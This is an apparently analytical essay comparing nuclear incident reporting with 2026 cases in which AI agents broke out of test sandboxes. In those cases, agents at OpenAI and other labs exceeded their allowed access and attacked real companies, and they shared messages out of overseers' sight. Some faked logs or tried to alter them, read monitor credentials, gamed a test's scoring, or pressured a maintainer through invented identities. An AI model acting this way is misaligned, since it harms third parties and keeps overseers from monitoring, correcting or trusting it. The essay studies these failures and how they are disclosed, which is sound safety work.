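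Believing a false report is worse than having no report. Operators who know only their own plant's record underestimate the rate by about half, but they have little evidence and remain unsure. If they believe the false report, they count 90 extra years as incident-free and almost rule out the correct figure. Their error also grows with time. If the fleet ran for 1,000 reactor-years with precursors occurring at the same rate, and all 30 were hidden, the deceived operators would estimate 1/1,100, or 0.0009 a year, when the full record would give 31/1,100, or 0.028.

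Nobody has to lie for an estimate of risk to come out too low. Operators who hear of no trouble at other plants will reach the same low figure if they assume that any trouble would have been reported. In Vienna, though, the Soviet experts made such a claim outright, for 100 reactor-years of RBMK operation.

Analysts make such updates in practice. In a training example from the NRC, a plant has lost outside power once in 9.2 years. Its record alone gives a rate of 0.11 a year, but the industry average is 0.036, and combining them gives 0.049. If other plants had concealed some of their power losses, the industry average would be too low, which would lower this plant's estimate too.

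### Where the arithmetic misleads

The example treats all precursors as equal, but some carry far more risk than others. Two of the 74 American precursors from 2015 to 2024, one of them the Duane Arnold storm, made up about 65% of the total risk. If the NRC had never learned of those two, it would have counted 97% of the precursors but only about a third of the risk. The estimate therefore depends more on which incidents people hide than on how many, and people are probably most tempted to hide the worst ones.

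The count also depends on the threshold, which the NRC raises for plants where even a fairly ordinary shutdown scores above one in a million. The NRC counted a power loss at South Texas in July 2024 that scored 4 in a million, but not a transformer fire at Waterford that March that scored 6 in a million, because the threshold at Waterford was 18 in a million.

Reporting and screening change over the years too. In the 1970s and 1980s the programme usually excluded failures of safety equipment if a backup was still available, and the NRC now thinks its counts for those decades are probably too low. The recorded number of precursors has fallen a great deal since then, so the real improvement may be larger than it looks. It is just as easy to mistake better reporting for greater danger, since a company's count may rise when it stops punishing staff for reporting.

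A design change interrupts a series of incident data. For example, the old rate of dangerous scrams no longer applied once Soviet engineers had replaced the RBMK's control rods. The score of a single event also depends on how well analysts understand the design. Analysts using a model built on the negative void coefficient in the RBMK design papers would probably have scored the Leningrad accident as mild. To score it properly, they would first have had to treat the accident as evidence against the model.

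A count of events means little without the amount of running time in which they occurred. Three precursors are alarming in 30 reactor-years but might be reassuring in 3,000. For nuclear power, the running time is easy to find because power stations are hard to hide and their years of operation are public. Outsiders more often lack records of the events. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* contains 1,250 events from around the world, but Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, questioned whether such a collection can be complete. If a country contributes few events, researchers may be unable to tell whether its reactors run well or its operators don't report incidents.

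### Estimates for AI models

Outsiders may not know how many incidents an AI developer's agents have caused or how many times the agents have run. Suppose one developer reports eight escapes from its sandboxes and another reports two. If the first developer's agents ran a million times and the second's ran 50,000 times, the second has five times the escape rate, even though it reported a quarter as many escapes. Publishing the number of runs would protect the more candid company from misleading comparisons. But it might also reveal how much research a company does or how many customers it has, so a developer could have commercial reasons to refuse.

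The number of runs is a crude measure because an agent that spends a day attacking a practice network has far more chances to escape than one that summarises a document. Only runs that a person or a monitor checked should count, since an unchecked run may include an escape that nobody noticed. The Poisson formula also requires runs to be independent, and they are not. Ten thousand copies of one model given the same task may well all find the same security hole, or all miss it.

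Rapid turnover of models weakens the estimate further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model escaped 4 times in 200,000 runs and that its successor arrives three months later. If the developer thinks a tenth of this evidence applies to the new model, it should count it as 0.4 escapes in 20,000 runs. The estimated rate is still one in 50,000, but it is now based on little evidence. After 20,000 runs of the new model without an escape, the developer would halve the estimate. If the old evidence had kept its full weight, the same runs would have lowered the estimate by only 9%. When models are replaced frequently, a short period without escapes therefore reassures developers more, even though a more capable new model may be better at escaping.

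AI developers have one advantage over reactor operators. Their agents can complete more runs in a week than a reactor fleet accumulates reactor-years in decades. A developer that checks its logs can measure fairly common faults within the life of a single model, but rare and severe faults are still hard to measure.

Some evidence also remains useful after a model is replaced. Developers can pool records of how often a sandbox had a way out, how often a monitor caught a forbidden action, and how long staff took to respond. Each of these has its own denominator. Together they would help developers estimate the chance that every remaining barrier fails once an agent has left its sandbox, much as the NRC does for reactors after a power cut. The barriers may still need retesting with each new model, because one that stopped a weaker agent may not stop a stronger one.

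Developers can also recreate an incident, which nobody would do with a reactor. They can repair the sandbox, put a newer model in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it behaves the same way. This lets them estimate the rate for a model that has had no incident of its own, although the estimate is imperfect because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. A rival developer could run the same experiment on its own models if it knew the task, tools and settings, but a brief public notice may well omit them.

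## What OpenAI's staff saw before its agents broke into Hugging Face

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff had seen the same kind of behaviour at least three times. OpenAI describes most of this in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published an outside assessment the same day. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. For the weeks before that, when staff could still have prevented the intrusion, outsiders depend on OpenAI's own account.

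| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw both around 26 May | Unclear, but the warning did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced the scan to a test and advised that the test need not stop | Acting, probably because staff misjudged the danger |
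| 4 to 7 July | Crashed a shared service that they had taken over | Security staff repaired the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | Analysing, because leaders lacked the earlier findings |
| 8 to 13 July | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed | Noticing |
| 16 to 21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July and announced it on 21 July | Noticing, until an alert on 19 July |

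### The message board

OpenAI trained and tested the agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents needed common software, so they could use Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that fetches and stores software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents shared one login for it. It therefore connected agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart and gave them a possible way out of their sandboxes.

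On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and attacked Artifactory to try to reach the internet. The attack failed, but the agent left a file behind. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. The next day more agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from these notes.

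On the same day, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that anyone could have found online, and used them to create files on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Agents had also probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

OpenAI's training had accidentally encouraged this sort of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One agent, told to recreate software that it could test but not see, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run behind the research model that led the July intrusion. It found that as training went on, agents had probed their surroundings more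 and more, and that unauthorised data sharing between them had also risen sharply.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team it was or whether the team filed a report. On 11 June, the company began training a new "highly persistent" model, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. This model apparently later led the intrusion. It could use Artifactory and read the messages that earlier models had left there.

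### The alert of 27 June

ExploitGym is a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool warned staff that something was scanning the research network. The on-call responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to get into the rest of the network. They advised that the test did not have to stop.

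OpenAI does not explain why the responders gave this advice when they had worked out most of what was happening. One plausible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are told to attack computer systems, so signs of a real attack may have looked like a normal test. If Dyatlov is right, RBMK crews made a similar mistake when they blamed faulty signals for power alarms after a scram.

### The repair of 5 July

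The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account, altered settings, and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaws and brought a rebuilt version online. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

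The repair wiped the old messages but could not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained this model while both the message board and the route to the internet were available. Its agents set up a new board on 8 July by putting messages in folder names instead of files.

OpenAI says the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But an internal team had seen the board in late May, and on-call responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the leaders' investigation began.

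Divisions between teams probably explain part of this. Security staff look for intruders, stolen credentials and faulty software, while alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue their developers' intended goals, look for cheating and deception. An agent that leaves notes in a software store for other agents concerns both teams, and either could easily consider it minor. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

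This explanation fits May better than June, because the on-call responders of 27 June presumably belonged to the same incident response operation as the leaders of 5 July. Their finding therefore had to move up one hierarchy rather than across to another department.

OpenAI passed on the software flaw much more effectively than the news about the agents. It reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July, the day after the investigation began. Software companies routinely tell suppliers about vulnerabilities in private, so the responders knew whom to tell and what to send. There was no comparable routine for reporting that a model had started cooperating with other agents without permission.

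It is uncertain how much the leaders would have done differently if they had known everything. They already knew that a test had ended with the takeover of an internal service, and the tests restarted two days later. But knowing about the message board would have given them a reason to examine the model as well as the software, and to doubt that new software would solve the problem.

### How the intrusion went unnoticed

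From 10 July, agents collected Hugging Face users' credentials that were publicly visible online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in the site to run their own code on 41 of its servers and copy private data. They went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI did not know any of this was happening.

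The agents wrote out their plans in their chains of thought, where OpenAI could have read them. OpenAI already had programs that check such text for misconduct, and ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

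Unlike reactors, agents can tamper with the evidence about themselves, so a developer cannot assume that its records will stay accurate as models improve. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers to the test. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the scoring program accept those answers, and they tried to alter the logs of their own actions as part of this effort. In the cases OpenAI observed, these attempts did not change the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. On 19 July, however, agents also read credentials belonging to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

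Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents but said the company did not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events, using leading commercial models. The safeguards on those models blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run.

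On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own network. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its breach, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies recognised that they were investigating the same event only when they compared their evidence.

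OpenAI announced its role the next day, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the attack on its own network. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company noticed its agents' hacking only after someone had notified the FBI. The two accounts are compatible, since Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI's first statement left out the observations of late May, the alert of 27 June and the investigation of 5 July, so a reader could have concluded that the company's first sign of trouble came in mid-July.

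### How clear the warnings were

OpenAI says the warnings are easier to see in hindsight. In its technical report, it acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have". Hindsight bias is a real concern, and outsiders cannot tell how much the 27 June alert stood out because OpenAI has not published how many alerts its responders handled that summer or how many came to nothing.

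But the responders could see at the time that the isolation had failed. OpenAI wanted the agents in most of its tests to work separately, and the responders had found them exchanging messages and using a supporting service to move through the network. They could have judged both facts serious without knowing that the agents would attack another company two weeks later.

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The Soviet document of 1986 similarly blamed the Chernobyl disaster on a combination of unlikely events. The three factors OpenAI lists had already occurred together at the company in May, when agents that could not complete their tasks kept trying and asked each other for help.

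OpenAI also had some warning about the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that used more reasoning on a task were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can use, to measure the most its models could do. Anyone who knew what had happened in May would have had reason to expect trouble from a long test with many tasks that might be impossible.

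### The new escalation protocol

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. Its triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past a boundary, both of which staff had seen by the end of May.

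Monitors that read the agents' reasoning now automatically alert researchers and security engineers. OpenAI aims to send these alerts within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts go out at any hour, and if recipients can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to continue the test, and their own investigation had found that it was real. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still working out its severity levels. OpenAI might still give a low rating to a warning about network scanning during a hacking test.

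On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of a machine outside their container and created an administrator account. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come before all three actions.

The protocol could still fail if false alarms are common. Pausing a large training run is expensive, and responders who have paused several over false alarms may start to dismiss alarms too readily. OpenAI is also building a system that ends evaluations when nobody answers an alert, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. Automatic shutdown would remove the pressure on responders, but someone would still have to decide how sensitive the system should be.

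### Warnings from employees

Automatic monitors cannot replace employees who raise concerns and managers who listen to them. On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that employees' earlier warnings to executives had brought no change. OpenAI's technical report, published a month before, does not mention any such warnings. If they covered the behaviour that staff saw in May and June, poor communication is only part of the explanation, because some people with the power to act had been warned and did not act. In its blog post, OpenAI concedes something close to this in general terms, listing weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" among the causes of the incident.

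OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time of the newspaper's report. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, one as the technical contact for METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that staff can no longer tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month leads to dismissal the next. OpenAI disputes that it punished the researchers for speaking out about safety. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

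Outsiders cannot easily settle this dispute, and both sides have an interest in it. The effect on incident reporting depends less on who is right than on what the remaining employees believe. Companies need rules on sensitive information, and a researcher who breaks them may well deserve to lose the job. But if staff are unsure which discussions with outside experts are legitimate and which count as mishandling, the cautious choice is to share less, and the next team that sees something odd might keep it to itself.

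### The comparison with Chernobyl

In both cases, some people knew about the danger and others who needed to know did not. The warning about the RBMK's control rods had to pass down from the designers to the control room, while the warning about the message board had to pass up from staff close to the tests to the leaders of the response.

OpenAI has not described any rule like the Leningrad director's ban on sharing the shift log, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone hid the message board from colleagues. Only a few employees used the research model, so few people may have known how it tended to behave, but this is a guess. Before July, people at OpenAI failed to pass on information that they were apparently free to share, so secrecy is a poor explanation for what went wrong inside the company.

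OpenAI also had far less time. The internal team made its observation in May, about six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, while the tests that revealed the positive scram effect took place more than two years before the explosion at Chernobyl. A memo or a monthly meeting might have been fast enough for the Soviet stations, but not for agents that could take over several groups of servers in half a day.

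OpenAI released its technical report 37 days after discovering its own role, whereas the Soviet delegation took four months and still left out the effect of the rods. OpenAI also disclosed facts that reflect badly on it, including its responders' advice on 27 June and the rewards it had given for breaking into things. But it did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini points out. Other developers would need those to repeat the test properly on their own models.

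But OpenAI published all this after another company had already made the intrusion public. Hugging Face had evidence that pointed to an OpenAI server, and state attorneys general were soon asking OpenAI to preserve documents. Before the intrusion, OpenAI had told JFrog about a software flaw, but its account mentions no warning to other developers that its agents were cooperating and getting out of their sandboxes. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have published the events of May and June if the agents had never harmed anyone outside the company. An earlier warning might have helped other developers. Axios reported that, within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had broken into real systems during testing.

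## How failures at AI developers became public in 2026

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its old cybersecurity tests. Staff began two days later, and by the next day they had found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time, and neither had the two victims the company was able to reach.

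By the end of September, failures at Meta, Google and Moonshot had also become public, along with many more at OpenAI. Most came out through people outside the company responsible, including journalists, independent researchers and a prime minister.

### Anthropic's search of old tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises for AI developers, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

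The most serious damage came from an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this never led it to stop. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials it collected there to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

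Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, began telling the victims four days later, and published after a week. It could probably have said much less. It even gave the number of runs, which outsiders usually don't know. Its staff had reviewed 141,006 runs, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in.

Anthropic also chose how to describe the incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment and listing how they differed from OpenAI's. That description fits the research model and perhaps Mythos 5, which reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the internet was a simulation. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model was willing to go on attacking a real company, and a better sandbox would have hidden that willingness without changing it. Readers can make this objection only because Anthropic published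 how each model behaved.

### One contractor, three developers

A week later the technology news site The Information published a similar story about Meta, the owner of Facebook. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann, 2026) cited unnamed people who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Fortune dates The Information's story to 6 August, while the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter demanding answers from Meta's chief executive, dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August.

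Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances", according to a statement quoted in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. On American public radio, Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague".

Google's failures became public later. Its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Google disclosed this after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, and that Irregular had been running these tests too.

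Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If Google's did as well, a single fault let models from three developers attack real companies. Irregular was then in much the same position as the RBMK's chief designer, who could warn every station at once. But Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault until the July review. Anyone who had closely read the logs of the April or May runs could have found the open connection months earlier.

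### The British government's tests

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an account of its own failure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

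They found that an agent running Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent had researched the people who maintained the project and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

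AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, about a fifth of the model's 43 runs. That is nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review, but the two rates measure different things. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, some of its prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, and it counted failed attempts. Anthropic counted only break-ins, and most of its runs presumably never reached the internet.

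AISI sells no models, so it had less reason than a developer to protect the models' reputation. It had its own reputation to protect, but it still openly admitted that it had not built real-time monitoring for the tests and had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

One of AISI's agents also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's staff had seen agents cooperating in this way two months earlier. If they had told other testers, AISI would have had a reason to watch for this behavior.

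On the same day as AISI, OpenAI published a report on two further incidents. In one, a model broke into a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

### What outsiders found

Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Frontier Security, an American research firm, ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in AISI's free sandbox software. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on 7 August that the model had broken out. The Next Web (2026) gives a milder account, in which a misconfiguration had left the sandbox open and Kimi found that it could reach GitHub. It used the connection to cheat on its test but did not attack anyone.

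The press has called all these cases "escapes." OpenAI's agents got past a working barrier, Claude and Kimi used a connection left open by mistake, and AISI had opened its connection on purpose. Readers can learn little about the models or the sandboxes from a count that combines these cases.

With a closed model, outsiders must rely on traces the agents leave on other people's systems. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found traces of OpenAI's agents from 13 May. OpenAI's technical report had already described an event on that date. An agent needed a protein database file, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and searched for it with a user's access token already exposed online. Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the agents had compromised two accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging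 Face's servers. He and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way into the servers but found no evidence of a breach.

OpenAI replied that its report had disclosed the 13 May event and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged. Both statements can be true, but readers of the report would have pictured an agent looking for a file, not agents testing the site's defences. OpenAI would also hardly have needed to notify Hugging Face privately if the report had covered everything.

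Outside researchers also traced activity on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, to OpenAI's agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of the agents' role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. If so, outsiders used public traces to discover something OpenAI had missed despite having internal logs.

More disclosures followed within days. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics on 18 June. The portal held only aggregate data, but he complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. OpenAI then said that its agents had used the websites of two American government agencies in unexpected ways, without compromising them. On the same day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, reported that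 agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Journalists were working on these stories at the same time, and on another story that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, so it is hard to say who was first.

### How long the facts took to come out

| Route | Failure | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
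|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI announced its role on 21 July | 3 days; 8 days for OpenAI's role |
| Developer | Claude's three break-ins | From April | 30 July | At least 13 weeks for the earliest |
| Government tester | Agents' actions in AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 4 August | 7 days |
| Outside researchers | Kimi K3 leaving its sandbox | Unclear | By 7 August | Unclear |
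| Outside researchers | Probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | 26 August in part; 17 September more fully | 15 weeks; 18 weeks |
| Journalists, then the developer | Muse Spark 1.1's break-in | Unclear | 5 or 6 August | Unclear |
| Journalists, then the developer | Gemini's three break-ins | May | August or September | At least 9 weeks |
| Foreign government | Entry to the Australian portal | 18 June | About 24 September | 14 weeks |
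| OpenAI, researchers and journalists together | US government websites; 53 user images | Unclear | About 25 September | Unclear |

A long delay does not prove that anyone was hiding something. Anthropic's earliest incident became public after at least 13 weeks, but nobody at the company knew of it until one week before then. Anthropic could have shortened the delay far more by reading its logs sooner than by publishing faster. For Google's break-ins and the Australian portal, it is unclear how much of the delay came before the company found out.

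Nearly every failure in the table reached somebody else's computers. Victims, researchers and journalists are much less likely to learn about a failure that stays inside a developer's network, as OpenAI's message board did at first. The public record therefore contains too few of the early, harmless incidents that would be most useful as warnings.

Even a selective disclosure can show that a fault exists. OpenAI's first statement left out most of what its staff had seen, but Anthropic learned from it what to search for. Such statements cannot show how common a fault is or which developer is safest, however many are published, because a company that has announced nothing may not have looked.

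### Tens of thousands of incidents

There have been many more incidents than the public cases suggest. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. Her unnamed sources described agents getting round restrictions, setting up message boards, leaving sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors.

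The article's count of incidents includes any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, even if the attempt failed. In some tests, staff were trying to make the models misbehave to find weaknesses. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. If they had run a million tests between them, 20,000 incidents would be a rate of 2%.

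Even with those caveats, the report is evidence against the idea that the Hugging Face intrusion came from a rare set of circumstances, because the behaviours that led to it seem to be routine in testing. The total doesn't show how many of the incidents could have ended as badly, since thousands of them may be copies of one agent finding the same hole. Mills found people at OpenAI who regard Hugging Face as a one-off, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, says it is the most severe case they have seen. Other executives and safety researchers told her they doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour.

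By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Altman admitted that the company's review of the agents' internet use had gone more slowly than he wanted.

### What a system card discloses

System cards are a more regular form of disclosure because developers publish them whether or not anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers, among other things, whether the model adds to the risks addressed in the company's safety policy and whether it behaves as intended. The cards can include unfavorable findings. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models and slightly easier than its predecessor to steer with harmful standing instructions.

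According to Mills, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. These were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping.

The figure therefore applies only to impossible tasks. Estimating how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use also requires knowing how often it gets such tasks. If one task in a hundred were impossible by accident, and the model never tried to escape otherwise, it would try in 0.015% of runs, or 15 in every 100,000.

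Some tests contain far more impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside assessment of the Hugging Face incident, reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. If 35% of the tasks were impossible, a model with the same tendency to escape would try to do so in about 0.5% of runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on that test in July, and 10,000 runs at this rate would include about 50 attempts. Most might fail, but the agents in July shared what they found, so one success could help hundreds of them.

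The 1.5% figure is still worth publishing because Anthropic and its critics can use it to check whether the next model does better on the same test. It is less informative about other companies' models, since each developer picks its own tests and decides how much to report. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and proposed that every developer run all the tests that any of them runs.

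A card also describes what the developer knew on the day of release. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5 before it announced what the model had done on PyPI.

### The assessment by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI came under pressure to explain the Hugging Face incident soon after its first statement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. On 28 July METR proposed how outsiders could investigate such incidents, which The Decoder covered in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research examine the incident.

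Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They received the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they could not themselves search OpenAI's systems.

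The investigators' access improved over the course of their work. OpenAI first chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, the company supplied a broader set of 1,196. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

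This evidence showed much more about the agents than OpenAI's report did. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, although their reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record so that it appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but they could not rule out more convincing fakes. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Instances of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

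OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to be published, while the investigators' private report contained more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of its employees'. The outside assessment therefore made public much that OpenAI had kept out of its own report, and OpenAI had no obligation to allow this.

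The limits on the investigation's scope matter more than the redactions. OpenAI formally set the period as 26 June to 13 July, longer than the 7 to 13 July that Forlini reported, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events of May, OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The seven questions agreed by the two sides all concern the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. None covers what OpenAI's employees knew or why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. A Chernobyl investigation with the same limits could have explained the control rods in detail without asking who had read the results from Ignalina.

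METR writes that it wants companies to keep inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader's comment under the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggests that the law should require companies to accept this after sufficiently serious incidents. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have to worry that a harsh report might stop companies from inviting them back.

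## Classification and security restrictions

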